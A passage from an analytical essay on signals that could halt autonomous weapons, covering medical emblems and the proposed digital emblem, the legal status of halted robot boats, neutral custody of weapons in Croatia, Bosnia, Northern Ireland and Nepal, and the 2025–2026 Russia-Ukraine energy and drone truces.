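Nardacci does not claim that current law requires any such design, and he deliberately avoids recommending one. Some of the options he lists are riskier for the weapon's owner than others. Warning an operator adds little risk, but a rule that the weapon must hold fire whenever a surrender is ambiguous would give the enemy a reason to create ambiguity.

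UN negotiators have concentrated on limiting how armies use autonomous weapons. In 2023 the UN expert group on these weapons agreed that states should, when necessary, limit the types of targets and the duration, area and scale of an operation. Such limits would reduce the number of surrendered people a weapon is likely to encounter. The group did not call for a beacon or any other standard surrender signal.

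### Ambulances, hospital ships and hospital computers

Medical transports can already signal an enemy's equipment not to attack. An annex to the 1977 protocol describes several signals that work from too far away to see a painted red cross. A medical aircraft can show a flashing blue light, which no other aircraft may use. It can also carry a transponder that answers an enemy's radar with an agreed code. Ships and aircraft can make a radio call that begins with "pan-pan" three times and the word "medical", then gives their position and route. Hospital ships can identify themselves to submarines with underwater sound signals.

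These signals help the enemy identify a medical transport, but they do not entitle it to protection. A bomber gains no protection by transmitting a medical code. To be protected, an aircraft must do medical work, collect no intelligence, and carry no weapons except small arms taken from the wounded or kept to defend the patients. It needs the enemy's agreement before it flies over territory the enemy holds. The enemy may order it to land for inspection and may seize it if it has broken the rules.

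The rules for medical ships go further and let an enemy order a halt. Under Article 23, a warship on the surface that can enforce its orders at once may order certain enemy medical ships to stop, leave or change course, and they must obey. A ship that clearly refuses risks losing its protection. States have therefore agreed to let an enemy stop some of their vessels, but these are unarmed, and the enemy could have stopped them anyway.

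A side that holds its fire when it sees a medical signal also risks little. In the first example of the inequality, South would lose 200 if North abused the halt command, an expected loss of 0.6 a year. Suppose North instead disguised a supply ship as a hospital ship, and South lost 2 by letting it pass. At the same chances of war and abuse, the expected loss would be 0.006 a year. Even if North were certain to cheat in a war, it would be only 0.02. South's weapons could still attack everything else, and its navy could stop and search the next suspicious hospital ship.

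The ICRC has been trying since 2020 to extend this protection to computer networks. Its proposed digital emblem would mark the systems of hospitals and Red Cross organizations so that military hackers and self-spreading malware could recognize and avoid them. One design from researchers in Zurich uses digital signatures to let attackers check that a recognized authority vouches for the emblem. Attackers must also be able to check without revealing themselves, since they probably won't look for an emblem if doing so exposes the attack.

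In October 2024 an international conference of states and Red Cross and Red Crescent societies supported further work on a digital emblem, and internet engineers began to develop a common technical standard. The emblem was still in development in 2025. Its main danger is that it also reveals the location of hospitals to criminals or to an army that ignores the law.

Malware designed to spare systems marked with a digital emblem would be a weapon that an enemy's signal could stop from attacking, which makes the emblem one of the closest software equivalents to a halt command. But like the blue light, the emblem would rule out a few targets and leave the weapon working. An army that accepts it gives up attacks on hospitals, which it has already promised not to make.

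### The legal status of a halted boat

None of these protections would cover the robot boats themselves, since Article 41 protects persons. Sparrow presumes there is no moral duty to spare a "surrendered" machine unless human lives are directly at stake, though he adds that it might be hard for a weapon to detect whether a vehicle has a crew.

Under Article 52, an object is a lawful target if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. The test in the law of naval warfare is much the same. A southern boat that has stopped on command is still armed and could resume fighting the next day, so North could probably sink it legally. To keep its halted boats safe, South needs a separate promise from North.

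The ban on perfidy might not help South either. It covers killing, injuring or capturing an enemy, and a crewless boat that sinks another crewless boat does none of these. *Perfidy and ruses of war*, from the NATO-linked cyber defence centre CCDCOE, points to a second gap, because deception is perfidy only if it exploits the enemy's belief that the laws of war require protection. Those laws don't require protection for a halted machine, so a fleet that pretended to halt and then attacked other machines might be using a lawful ruse, much like a decoy.

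The two governments could partly close this gap by agreeing in advance that the halt signal announces a ceasefire. According to a commentary quoted by Case Matrix Network, declaring a ceasefire while planning to betray it may be perfidy if people are killed or wounded as a result. *Treachery and Perfidy*, an army training text, notes that American army doctrine has also treated a false announcement of an armistice as treachery. If North faked a halt and then sank a crewed southern ship, it could be a war crime, but the legal position would still be unclear if it sank only robots.

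A treaty could go further and make the halt signal itself a protected signal. Article 38 already forbids deliberate misuse of the flag of truce and other internationally recognized protective signals, whether or not anyone dies. If the halt signal were one of these, a false halt would be illegal even in a battle between machines. South would still have to prove who sent the false signal, after already losing the boats.

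## Weapons under a neutral's lock: Croatia, Bosnia, Northern Ireland and Nepal

A navy that loses its boats to a false signal has little recourse afterwards. Some enemies have tried to protect themselves in advance by giving an outsider partial control over their weapons. In Croatia, United Nations (UN) troops held one of two keys to Serb arms depots. In Bosnia, UN officials could veto NATO air strikes. Two foreign statesmen inspected Irish Republican Army arms dumps, and in Nepal the UN monitored containers of rebel rifles by camera. The weapons' owners agreed to all four arrangements, whereas Ukraine never agreed to let anyone switch off its Starlink terminals.

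An outsider's padlock can prevent the owner from using a weapon or only give warning, depending on whether the outsider would fight to keep it closed. If the outsider would fight, the owner needs its consent to use the weapon. Otherwise the owner can take the weapon back at any time, but the outsider will notice and can tell the other side.

### Croatia's double locks

Serbs living in Croatia fought against its independence from Yugoslavia in 1991, with help from the Yugoslav army. In February 1992 the Security Council created a peacekeeping force for the areas where many of these Serbs lived. According to the United Nations (1996), the plan was to demilitarize these areas while UN troops protected everyone in them from armed attack.

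Local Serb units handed over tanks, artillery, mortars and anti-aircraft weapons. These went into depots with two locks, one controlled by the UN and the other by a local authority (Ekwall-Uebelhart and Raevsky, 1996, *Managing Arms in Peace Processes*). Neither was supposed to be able to open a depot alone, but the Serbs could break the UN's lock if the peacekeepers were not prepared to shoot them for it.

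On 22 January 1993 the Croatian army attacked in the south. According to Serbian Digest, a collection of press reports from the time, the attack began at 7.05 a.m. and Serb forces were emptying UN depots soon afterwards. By one estimate they recovered heavy weapons from about 200 depots. The Serbs had disarmed in return for protection that the UN then failed to provide, so it was reasonable for them to break in.

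Locking the weapons up again proved much harder. The Security Council demanded that Croatia withdraw and that the Serbs return the weapons they had taken. Croatia offered to withdraw its soldiers, though not its police, once the Serbs complied. The Serbs wanted Croatia to go back to its old positions first. An agreement in April called for 2,000 more UN troops to supervise both steps, but the reinforcements did not come and the fighting continued.

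A ceasefire in March 1994 brought a looser system of 185 storage sites, 136 on the Serb side and 49 on the Croatian side. Each side maintained its own weapons and kept them ready for use. UN soldiers lived at some sites but only visited most of them. If a local commander turned the soldiers away, they could assume that some weapons were gone. Owners also took weapons out openly for training. The Croatian news agency Hina reported that Serb forces once removed 20 tanks, five cannons and three armoured vehicles for a three-day exercise and promised to return them.

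UN headquarters in Zagreb acknowledged that either side could empty the sites quickly and easily. In November 1994, after NATO bombed an airfield that Serb aircraft were using, most of the heavy weapons in the eastern sector returned to their war positions. By then the locks were of little use to the UN except as a warning of trouble.

### The sector where the lock held

In the western sector, by contrast, the UN kept exclusive control of the stored weapons. Both Serbs and Croats lived there, and both handed over their weapons between 20 June and 7 July 1992. They still owned the weapons and could maintain them.

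When Croatia attacked further south in January 1993, Serb commanders in the west mobilized and considered seizing their weapons. The UN sector commander, General Carlos Zabala, and the head of civil affairs, Gerard Fischer, spent a night persuading them that the UN would protect them. Meanwhile, the Croats had noticed the Serb movements and sent forces to the line to meet an attack. Fischer's staff and UN officers then had to persuade the Croats to pull back too.

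Of the four cases, this is probably the closest to a neutral stopping unwanted escalation. Neither side in the sector had attacked, and each was reacting to the other's preparations. Zabala had no switch that could disarm anyone who refused. He succeeded because both sides believed him and moved slowly enough for him to reach them.

On 1 May 1995 Croatia attacked the western sector with about 7,200 troops. The Serbs had no time to get their tanks and artillery out of UN storage and into position. The roughly 2,000 UN soldiers there did not resist. A Russian military newspaper claimed that UN headquarters had ordered them off the main highway an hour before the attack, and Ekwall-Uebelhart and Raevsky say other sources in the area corroborated this. The town of Okučani fell the next day. The Croatian government put the deaths at 400, and UN relief workers counted 13,200 Serbs who fled.

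The Serbs in the western sector suffered something very close to a harmful halt. The lock worked as designed, no one forged or stole anything, and the Serbs could not use their heavy weapons on the day they needed them.

It is less clear that they lost the territory because of the lock. Some weapons and armed men had already returned to the sector before the attack. Across Croatia and Bosnia, about 60,000 Serb soldiers now faced some 220,000 opponents, and nearby Serb forces that had artillery made little use of it. With their own guns, the Serbs in the sector might have held out longer but still lost.

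Ekwall-Uebelhart and Raevsky put more of the blame on the UN. European monitors had accurately predicted the Croatian plan more than two years earlier. They argue that two well-chosen battalions on the highway could have held it long enough to greatly increase the attackers' losses, so the decision not to resist was political. A custodian that disarms one side has to defend that side or return its weapons in time, and the UN did neither.

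### Two keys for NATO's bombers

In Bosnia, the weapons under outside control belonged to NATO. In 1993 the Security Council declared Srebrenica, Sarajevo and four other besieged towns "safe areas", and NATO offered its aircraft. The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General Pursuant to General Assembly Resolution 53/35* (1999), an inquiry into the fall of Srebrenica, describes the "dual key" arrangement that followed, under which NATO could strike only if both its commander for southern Europe and the UN agreed.

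The plan had three levels. NATO would first strike targets that were visibly obstructing the Security Council's resolutions, then a wider set connected with the siege, and finally targets outside the besieged area. According to the United Nations, it and NATO disagreed almost immediately about what the arrangements meant.

A strike needed approval from both NATO and the UN. In a hypothetical case where NATO approved 90% of proposed strikes and the UN independently approved 30%, only 27% would go ahead. The result depends mostly on the more reluctant keyholder, so anyone who wanted to prevent a strike had to frighten only that one.

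The UN was easy to intimidate because the Bosnian Serb army could reach its lightly armed peacekeepers, while NATO's pilots were mostly out of reach. In May 1995 the Bosnian Serbs ignored a demand to return heavy weapons they had taken from UN collection points near Sarajevo. NATO responded by bombing an ammunition depot, and the Bosnian Serbs retaliated by taking several hundred peacekeepers hostage.

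The two keys had sometimes worked fairly quickly before then. On 5 August 1994, Bosnian Serb soldiers took a tank and three armoured vehicles from a UN collection site near Sarajevo at 3.50 a.m. By 7.15, according to Hina, the UN chief of staff was phoning their commanders to demand the weapons back, and a UN spokesman said air strikes were possible. NATO aircraft attacked a Serb vehicle that evening, most of a day after the seizure, and the Serbs returned the weapons.

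### Srebrenica and the transfer of the key

Bosnian Serb forces attacked Srebrenica on 6 July 1995. The Dutch battalion guarding the town for the UN asked for close air support, meaning air attacks to protect troops under fire. According to the UN's account, senior officers discouraged that request and another on 8 July, when the Serbs overran a Dutch observation post. The UN warned the Serbs on 9 July, and they defied the warning the next day. NATO aircraft bombed Serb vehicles on 11 July, but the town fell that afternoon. Over the following days, Serb forces killed about 8,000 Bosniak men and boys.

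Former decision-makers at a 2015 conference agreed that the cumbersome dual key had hampered an effective response. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's record of the meeting (2015) also cites Joris Voorhoeve, the Dutch defence minister in 1995, who thought a systematic threat of air power could have deterred attacks on the safe areas. But blaming a procedure is convenient for former officials, and Voorhoeve himself asked the UN to call off the air support on 11 July 1995 because he feared for the Dutch soldiers.

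The dual-key procedure also doesn't explain the delay in the first few days, when requests for air support stalled inside the UN's own chain of command and NATO had nothing to approve. The delay would probably have been the same if the UN had held the only key. The dual key mattered because it prevented NATO from acting without the UN.

The same pressure continued at Žepa, a smaller enclave that the Serbs attacked next. On 14 July the UN force commander, the French general Bernard Janvier, told his subordinate in Sarajevo that close air support could not be considered. Two lower-ranking officials suggested air strikes if the Serbs kept advancing, but according to the UN, their superiors did not accept the proposal. Boutros Boutros-Ghali, the UN secretary-general, reported that the Serbs had threatened to kill the Ukrainian peacekeepers there if NATO struck, and that Bosnian government forces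 had threatened to kill them if it did not.

In late July Boutros-Ghali moved the UN's key for air strikes from his civilian representative, Yasushi Akashi, to Janvier. On 28 August a mortar attack killed dozens of people at a market in Sarajevo. Janvier was away, so his subordinate, the British general Rupert Smith, turned the key in his place. On 30 August NATO began a bombing campaign that lasted about three weeks.

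The key's transfer from a diplomat to a soldier may not explain why it was then used. Janvier, the soldier who received it, had ruled out air support at Žepa less than two weeks earlier. The reduced risk of hostage-taking may matter more. By the end of August the last British peacekeepers had left Goražde, an enclave where the Serbs could easily have captured them. The massacre at Srebrenica had also made Western governments much more willing to fight. All these changes came within about seven weeks, so the record can't show how much the transfer contributed.

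When the UN hesitated in Bosnia, NATO's aircraft held their fire, but if a neutral hesitated over a halt command, the boats in the strait would keep firing.

### The IRA's arms dumps

The IRA had fought since about 1970 to end British rule in Northern Ireland. It was on ceasefire when the 1998 peace agreement was signed, but it kept its weapons. Unionist politicians, who wanted Northern Ireland to stay British, were reluctant to share power with the IRA's political allies while the IRA was still armed, but the IRA would not do anything that looked like surrender.

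In May 2000 the IRA agreed to let two outsiders inspect some of its arms dumps. They were Martti Ahtisaari, a former president of Finland, and Cyril Ramaphosa, a senior member of South Africa's African National Congress. All the Northern Irish parties had approved them, according to The Irish Times' *Weapons inspectors in office for a year*. The two men reported to an international commission on disarmament led by a Canadian general, John de Chastelain.

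After their first visit, in June, Ahtisaari and Ramaphosa (2000) announced that they had "ensured that the weapons and explosives cannot be used without our detection". They returned that October and found that nobody had tampered with the dumps. They found the same the following May (Ahtisaari and Ramaphosa, 2001).

The IRA could still open the dumps whenever it liked, and the inspectors could only report it, perhaps months later. Their third visit was due in the first quarter of 2001 but took place in May, seven months after the second. An IRA spokesman told the republican newspaper An Phoblacht that the delay was partly due to an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease. If the inspectors relied on seals instead of remote sensors, the IRA could have used the weapons long before anyone noticed a broken seal.

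The inspectors did not see every dump. Cadwallader, a journalist, reported that they were thought to have visited three, in the south-west of the island. Lord Laird, a unionist member of the House of Lords, asked the British government whether the visits had produced a detailed list of the weapons and, if not, what use the visits were. The government's reply stressed the "very important assurance" that nobody could use these weapons undetected (Hansard, 2000). David Trimble, the unionist leader, called the inspections an immediate confidence-building measure but not a permanent solution, The Irish Times reported.

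Trimble's description seems fair. The IRA gave up little, and it linked its cooperation to British promises to withdraw troops and reform the police. When the power-sharing government collapsed in October 2002, the IRA broke off contact with de Chastelain's commission, and the inspectors could not stop it. In September 2005 the commission reported that the IRA had put all its weapons beyond use. The inspections may have helped by giving each side time to test the other, but five more years of negotiation also helped.

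The inspectors did solve one problem that Coe and Vaynman identified. They saw the dumps and told the public only that the weapons were secure, not where they were. The IRA was much weaker than the British army and depended on concealment, so it could hardly have let British soldiers inspect the dumps. It took a similar risk by letting Ahtisaari and Ramaphosa inspect them, but only for a few dumps.

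### Nepal's containers

Nepal's Maoist rebels fought the government for ten years in a war that killed some 15,000 people, according to Scoop's *Government, Maoists Agree On Key Details Of UN Monitoring Of Peace Accord* (2006). The two sides made peace in November 2006. One of the hardest questions was what to do about the weapons, as Daily News' *Arms accord a strong start for Nepal's peace process* (2006) explains, and the two sides agreed that the rebels would lock theirs up and keep the keys.

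The *Agreement on the Monitoring of Arms and Armies*, signed in December 2006, describes in unusual detail a lock that serves as a warning. Nepal's Maoist fighters would live in seven main camps and 21 smaller ones. Their weapons would be stored in white shipping containers behind a fence at the main camps, with each weapon's type, calibre and serial number on a list. The UN supplied a single lock for each container, and the Maoist camp commander held the key.

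A camera filmed the containers day and night and fed a screen in the UN's office at the camp. A device on each door recorded when it opened. Anyone opening a door, for an inspection for example, had to switch off a safety button first. Otherwise, sirens would sound in the offices of both the UN and the Maoist commander. UN monitors could also inspect at random and without notice, with a Maoist representative present.

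The rebels kept some weapons out of the containers to guard the camps, up to 30 at each of the seven main camps and 15 at each of the 21 smaller ones, for a maximum of 525. They had to store homemade bombs well away from the main camps, under armed guard.

The Nepalese army agreed to lock up the same number of weapons as the Maoists, under the same kind of lock and siren, and it kept its own key too. But because the army owned more weapons, it gave up a smaller share of them. If the rebels stored 3,000 weapons and the army owned 90,000 (both figures invented), the army would also lock up 3,000. The rebels would have at most 525 left for guard duty, while the army would still have 87,000. The army promised to keep most of its soldiers in barracks, but it could still guard the border, airports, banks and important officials.

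The rebels accepted this at least partly because they could undo it. If the army had attacked the camps, a Maoist commander could have opened the containers with his own key and rearmed his fighters within minutes. The Serbs in western Croatia did not have this option in 1995.

UN monitors began registering weapons in January 2007 and left four years later, and the war did not resume. That isn't strong evidence that the locks worked, because the Maoists had little reason to break them. They joined the government in 2007 and won the most seats in an election the following year. Neither side tested the sirens with a surprise attack.

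### Whose weapons, and how fast

Three of the four arrangements mainly covered the weapons of non-state forces. The Croatian Serbs, the IRA and the Maoists all wanted something besides safety from their opponents' weapons, such as recognition or a share of power. Two navies in a disputed strait already belong to recognized governments, so a neutral has less to offer them.

Croatia and Nepal put some of their own weapons under these systems, Croatia in 49 storage sites and Nepal's army in containers, but both could take the weapons back. Only the NATO countries accepted a veto that they could not simply override, and they did so in someone else's war, where Bosnians bore most of the consequences if the UN refused its consent. No government in these cases let a neutral lock away weapons that it needed for its own defence and could not recover by itself.

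None of the systems could have stopped a fight within seconds. Zabala needed a night in Croatia, the two-key system in Bosnia took most of a day when it worked well, and inspectors visited the IRA's weapons every few months. Nepal's sirens could sound at once, but people still had to decide how to respond.

A warning is useful only if the other side can respond before the weapons are back in action. Suppose Nepal's rebels needed six hours to empty a container and march to the nearest town, and the army needed three hours to defend the town. The siren would then have given the army enough time. An autonomous boat with its ammunition on board could fire seconds after its owner switched it back on, so an alarm would be almost worthless.

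The two navies could make the boats slower to restart. After a clash, each could tow its boats into harbour, unload the ammunition and store it in containers under a neutral's cameras, while keeping its own keys. If reloading the fleet took two days, the other navy would have most of that time to reload as well. South would not be defenceless in the way the Serbs in western Croatia were, since it could start reloading whenever it felt threatened. But North could not tell from the cameras whether South was preparing to attack or only afraid of being attacked, and might rush to reload first.

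## Drone and missile truces between Russia and Ukraine

Since March 2025, Russia and Ukraine have repeatedly tried to stop one part of their war, usually the drone and missile strikes on power stations and oil refineries, while fighting the rest. No neutral party could lock these weapons, and either government could resume its strikes with a single order. The truces and the refused offers show which strikes each side wanted to stop, and when.

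### The energy pause of March 2025

In early March 2025 President Zelensky proposed a "truce in the sky" that would have stopped missile, bomb and long-range drone attacks on energy and other civilian infrastructure. On 11 March Ukraine accepted a full 30-day ceasefire. Russia refused unless the terms limited Ukraine's military strength, for example by ending foreign military aid, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine informs US about Russia's energy ceasefire violations, Ukrainian official says*. Reuters' *Russia and Ukraine accuse each other of breaching energy truce* (2025) reports that President Putin asked who would monitor a ceasefire and said Ukraine would use it to mobilize and rearm.

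A week later President Trump proposed that both sides stop only their strikes on energy infrastructure, for 30 days. The Kremlin (2025) said that Putin agreed during their call on 18 March and immediately gave the order to stop. The White House announced a ceasefire on "energy and infrastructure", which sounds much broader. Russia Matters' *Readouts of Trump-Putin Call Reaffirm Divergence of US, RF Views* treats the difference as substantive.

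At the time, Russia was increasingly hitting Ukrainian gas production, and Ukrainian drones had caused lasting outages at major Russian refineries (S&P Global, 2025). Mykhailo Honchar, a Ukrainian energy expert, claims that Russia lobbied for the pause through Trump's envoy because the refinery strikes were among its worst problems. He is not a neutral source, but the terms fit his account. Russia refused a halt at the front, where its larger army was attacking, and accepted one that protected its refineries.

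The two sides never signed a common text. The Kremlin published a list of covered facilities that included refineries, pipelines, power stations, substations and dams. Meduza's *Kremlin publishes list of energy infrastructure covered under partial ceasefire* (2025) notes that the Kremlin dated the pause from 18 March. Ukraine counted from 25 March, when it reached its own agreement with the Americans. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, March 26, 2025* (2025) found the terms too unclear to evaluate. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Kremlin accuses Ukraine of effectively disregarding energy strike moratorium* (2025) gives the Kremlin's end date as 16 April, but Russian officials later said 18 April.

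Nobody monitored the pause in attacks on energy sites, and both governments complained to Washington. The fullest account is the Kyiv Independent's *‘There was no ceasefire’* (2025). Ukraine counted more than 30 Russian attacks on energy sites after 25 March and eight in the week before that date. Most hit substations, local power plants and gas networks, and the largest installations were not damaged. Ukraine stopped hitting refineries and fuel depots. The Kremlin accused Ukraine of daily violations, but the newspaper found little evidence of them.

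Honchar called the result a change of Russian tactics, not a ceasefire. That seems a little harsh, since both sides stopped their most damaging energy strikes for about a month. But Russia kept up its other attacks, and in April its missiles killed 20 people in Kryvyi Rih and 35 in Sumy.

### Truces for Easter and a parade

The day after Russia declared the energy pause over, Putin announced a 30-hour Easter truce covering all fighting. Zelensky reported nearly 3,000 Russian violations, but the fighting eased in some places, and Ukraine's estimate of Russian casualties fell below 1,000 a day for the first time in months. Zelensky proposed following the truce with a 30-day halt to long-range drone and missile strikes on civilian infrastructure, but Russia did not accept. Putin then declared a three-day truce for Victory Day in May, and Ukraine again asked for 30 days.

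Much the same happened in 2026. A 32-hour Easter truce, which Zelensky had proposed and Putin had scheduled, ended with Ukraine claiming more than 400 violations. On 29 April, Putin told Trump he was ready to pause the fighting around the Victory Day parade on 9 May. Moscow had already scaled back the parade for fear of Ukrainian attacks, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine proposes long-term ceasefire after Putin floats 'Victory Day' truce with Trump* (2026). Zelensky asked whether Putin meant "a few hours of security for a parade in Moscow, or something more".

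Ukraine then proposed its own truce from 6 May, two days before Russia's was due to begin. Moscow never confirmed that it would comply, and strikes continued. On 7 May Ukrainian drones hit a refinery in Perm for the second time in eight days. Reuters' *Russia continues to violate Kyiv-proposed ceasefire, Zelenskiy says* reports that Russia had warned embassies to evacuate Kyiv because it might retaliate if the celebrations were attacked. On 8 May Zelensky signed a decree ordering his forces to spare a defined area of central Moscow during the parade, and many Ukrainians enjoyed the decree as a joke at Putin's expense. Mediators arranged a truce for 9 to 11 May, and each side accused the other of breaking it.

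### A pause for the cold in January 2026

Russia stepped up its air strikes on Kyiv at the start of 2026, with major attacks on 9 and 13 January, and thousands of people lost their heating in freezing weather (DW (2026)). On 29 January Trump announced that Putin had agreed to spare Kyiv and other towns for a week. The next day DW reported that the Kremlin had confirmed a pause only for Kyiv, and only until 1 February, three days after Trump's announcement.

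Ukraine said it was ready to reciprocate. Within hours of the announcement, Russia launched 111 drones and a ballistic missile, mostly at regions near the border and the front, according to Infobae's *Rusia lanzó un misil balístico y 111 drones contra Ucrania* (2026). On 3 February, Zelensky said Russian strikes were again targeting the power grid. Kyiv was at minus 20 degrees that day, according to Kent's *Russia's peace bid in doubt ahead of trilateral talks* (2026).

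Putin gave up very little by sparing one city for a few days. A short pause also lets an attacker save missiles for a bigger raid. The timing of the February strikes fits this explanation but doesn't prove that Russia planned it that way.

### Trump's energy ceasefires

In April 2026 Ukraine offered, through Washington, to stop its own strikes if Russia stopped attacking Ukrainian energy infrastructure. Moscow replied that it preferred an overall peace deal (Reuters' *Zelenskyy says he stands by ceasefire proposal to Russia* (2026)). In June Putin refused a mutual halt to long-range strikes, saying that Russia's strikes were "more destructive" than Ukraine's, so it had no reason to stop. IBTimes UK's *Putin Rejects Ukraine Ceasefire Proposal, Says Russian Strikes Are 'More Destructive'* also quotes him as admitting that Ukrainian strikes had contributed to fuel shortages, though he called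 these "not critical". In July, when the press reported that Washington and Kyiv were discussing a similar plan, the Kremlin called it "too early" (Orlova (2026), in *Kremlin Shrugs Off Reports of US-Ukraine Air Truce Plan*).

By September, oil prices were climbing and Trump was criticizing Ukraine for striking refineries. On 14 September he announced that both countries had agreed to spare energy targets. Zelensky said he was ready to do so if Russia was (Straits Times' *Zelensky says Ukraine ready for ‘de-escalatory steps’* (2026)), but Russia had not agreed.

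Trump again announced an "energy ceasefire" on 11 October, two days after lifting sanctions so that Russia could sell almost two million tonnes of diesel. Neither side confirmed it. "They agreed because I said they agreed," he told reporters (Raufoglu, *Zelenskyy Accuses Russia Of Breaking Trump's Cease-Fire On Energy Strikes*, 2026). The next day the Kremlin rejected a separate Ukrainian request for a 60-day total ceasefire to hold elections. Its spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said, "we do not want a ceasefire" (Irish Times, *Kremlin rejects Ukraine’s offer of a 60-day truce and presidential elections*, 2026).

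Ukraine spared the refineries from the first night but continued its other drone attacks. Russia struck six Ukrainian energy sites on 12 October. It may have hit none the following night, since its defence ministry's daily summary mentioned none, according to KSL's *Russia hits no energy targets in Ukraine for first time*, but Zelensky says Russia hit energy sites three nights in a row. Russia's own defence ministry announced that it had struck six power plants on 14 October. At least 600,000 people lost power (AP's *Zelenskyy says Russia keeps striking Ukraine’s energy sites despite Trump ceasefire push*).

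Ukrainian drones hit a Russian oil refinery on 15 October, and Zelensky told the Financial Times, "We're done." DeCamp (2026), in *Ukraine Hits Russian Oil Refinery as Zelensky Says He’s ‘Done’*, reports that Peskov claimed Russia had never noticed a halt.

Even so, Ukraine hit fewer refineries until the end of October. Then it stepped up the campaign, and by late November Russian refineries were processing 45% less crude oil, by industry estimates. Putin complained on 24 November that Kyiv was ignoring Trump's request, and promised retaliation (Korea Times' *Putin says Ukraine hits Russian oil plants despite Trump's requests, promises retaliation*, 2026). Meanwhile, Ukraine's energy ministry counted 79 Russian attacks on energy and fuel sites in one week, according to Soha's *Nga*, a Vietnamese report.

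Talks in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November produced a prisoner exchange but no major progress (AP's *Russia-Ukraine talks yield prisoner exchange but no major progress toward peace* (2026)). On 29 November Zelensky offered to stop fighting along the current front line, which he called a very big compromise (Báo Mới's *Tổng thống Zelensky chấp nhận đóng băng chiến tuyến* (2026)). By early December the two sides had no date for another round, and the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, doubted that Russia was serious about the talks (Hyatt (2026), in *Marco Rubio casts doubt on Russian seriousness in peace talks, WSJ reports*).

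### Whether the weaker side asks for the halt

Ukraine has the smaller army and made most of the broad truce offers, which gives some support to the idea that the weaker side asks for a halt. But Ukraine kept making offers when its position improved. Zelensky offered to freeze the front in November 2026, when Ukrainian drones were doing some of their worst damage to Russian refineries and his commanders were claiming gains on the ground.

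Putin also asked for truces, though Russia was stronger overall. His Victory Day parade was held in the open, within reach of Ukrainian drones. Each government seems to have asked for a halt to the attacks that threatened it most at the time. For Ukraine these were usually the whole Russian air campaign, and for Russia they were strikes on a parade or, if Honchar is right, on its refineries.

### Whether the side that gains refuses to stop

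Putin's answer in June is close to a textbook case of a state refusing to stop a weapon because it is working. In a simple model, two such states could still agree to a halt if each valued the damage it would avoid more than the damage it would stop inflicting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Russian strikes do 10 units of damage to Ukraine each month, Ukrainian strikes do 6 to Russia, and each government values inflicting a unit of damage at 0.8 times as much as avoiding one. A mutual halt would then be worth 10 − 0.8 × 6 = 5.2 a month to Ukraine but 6 − 0.8 × 10 = −2 to Russia, so Russia would refuse.

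If Ukraine's strikes improve until they cost Russia 9, the halt is worth 1 to Russia and 2.8 to Ukraine, and both should accept. If they improve further and cost Russia 13, Ukraine becomes the one that refuses, because the halt is now worth −0.4 to it. Writing $D_R$ and $D_U$ for the damage to Russia and Ukraine and $w$ for the weight of 0.8, both sides gain only if

$$w < \frac{D_R}{D_U} < \frac{1}{w}$$

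With $w = 0.8$, both governments prefer a truce only if the damage to Russia is between 80% and 125% of the damage to Ukraine. If both care more about hurting the enemy than about protecting themselves, $w$ is above 1 and no ratio of damage makes both prefer a truce.

On this model, Russia should have become more interested in a halt as its refineries failed. By November Putin wanted Ukraine to stop, but he showed no sign of offering to stop Russia's strikes in return. One explanation is that winter also made Russia's strikes more damaging. If Ukraine lost 15 a month to them, a halt would be worth 9 − 0.8 × 15 = −3 to Russia. Liana Fix of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom Soha quotes, thought that Moscow saw an advantage in its air campaign before winter. Putin may also want things from the war that the model leaves out.

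Russia and Ukraine have both paused strikes that were working. Russia did so in January 2026, and Ukraine twice stopped attacking refineries. The United States had asked for all three pauses.

### Bargaining with Washington

In October 2026 Ukraine had reason to fear refusing to stop its strikes on Russian refineries, because American officials had reportedly threatened to cut off intelligence and weapons sales if the strikes continued. According to AP, SpaceX also imposed its October speed cap on the satellite terminals of Ukrainian drones during the pause. The Jerusalem Post's *Volodymyr Zelensky resumes attacks on Russian refineries after US withdraws intelligence* reports that Zelensky condemned a withdrawal of American intelligence.

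Trump wanted the refineries left alone because he blamed Ukraine for high diesel prices and the midterm elections were approaching on 3 November. Most analysts thought his war with Iran had raised prices much more.

Each government also used the truces to make the other look bad to Trump. In April 2025 Peskov cited the energy pause as proof that Putin was serious about peace, while Zelensky cited Russian violations in asking for more sanctions. A government risks little by making an offer that the enemy is sure to refuse, so some of Ukraine's broader offers may have been partly for show. But Ukraine did give up real military pressure by not attacking the refineries for about a month in 2025 and for several days in 2026.

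Putin feared that Ukraine would rearm during a ceasefire, which was plausible because Western weapons would have kept arriving. This fear doesn't explain why he also proposed truces of a day or two, unless he thought they were too short for Ukraine to benefit.

### What a halt command would have changed

The Russian Defence Ministry (2025) said that seven Russian drones were already flying towards Ukrainian energy sites when Putin ordered the pause on 18 March 2025, and that Russian forces had to shoot them down, six with a ground-based air defence system and one with a fighter jet. If this is true, a halt command would have stopped the drones sooner and saved them. Ukraine replied that Russia had launched 145 drones and six missiles that night (Kyiv Independent's *Russia claims it downed 7 own drones to uphold energy ceasefire*). On those figures, Russia shot down about one in twenty of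 its own drones and chose to let the rest fly on, and a halt command would not have changed that choice.

A government with a working halt command would also find it harder to blame violations on units that had not received the order, but neither side seems to have relied much on that excuse. Russia and Ukraine argued mostly about when the pause began, which sites it covered and who had broken it first. A digitally signed halt with a time stamp could have settled when the pause began.

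Sparing some targets and not others is harder to automate. A drone's software would have needed a list of protected sites to obey the energy pause. Honchar says the locations of Ukraine's energy sites are well known, but Ukraine refused to give anyone their coordinates or a complete list. A partial list would be most likely to leave out the small substations that Russia kept hitting. A pause limited to Kyiv would have been easier to program, but a drone barred from Kyiv can still attack Zaporizhzhia, where Russian drones killed three people the night after Trump's announcement in January.

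If both governments wanted to stop, they could have done so without a halt command, because neither energy pause depended on stopping attacks a few minutes sooner. Ukraine spared Russian refineries for days at a time using ordinary orders. When Russia struck six power plants on 14 October 2026, it announced the attack itself.

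## Proposed signals for uncrewed ships and aircraft, and the state of talks

Most proposals for uncrewed ships and aircraft aim to prevent an accidental war, usually between the United States and China, whereas the truces between Russia and Ukraine were attempts to limit a war already under way. Under these proposals, each navy would know more about what the other's machines are doing but would not gain the ability to stop them. The proposals are modeled on a 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies.

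### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

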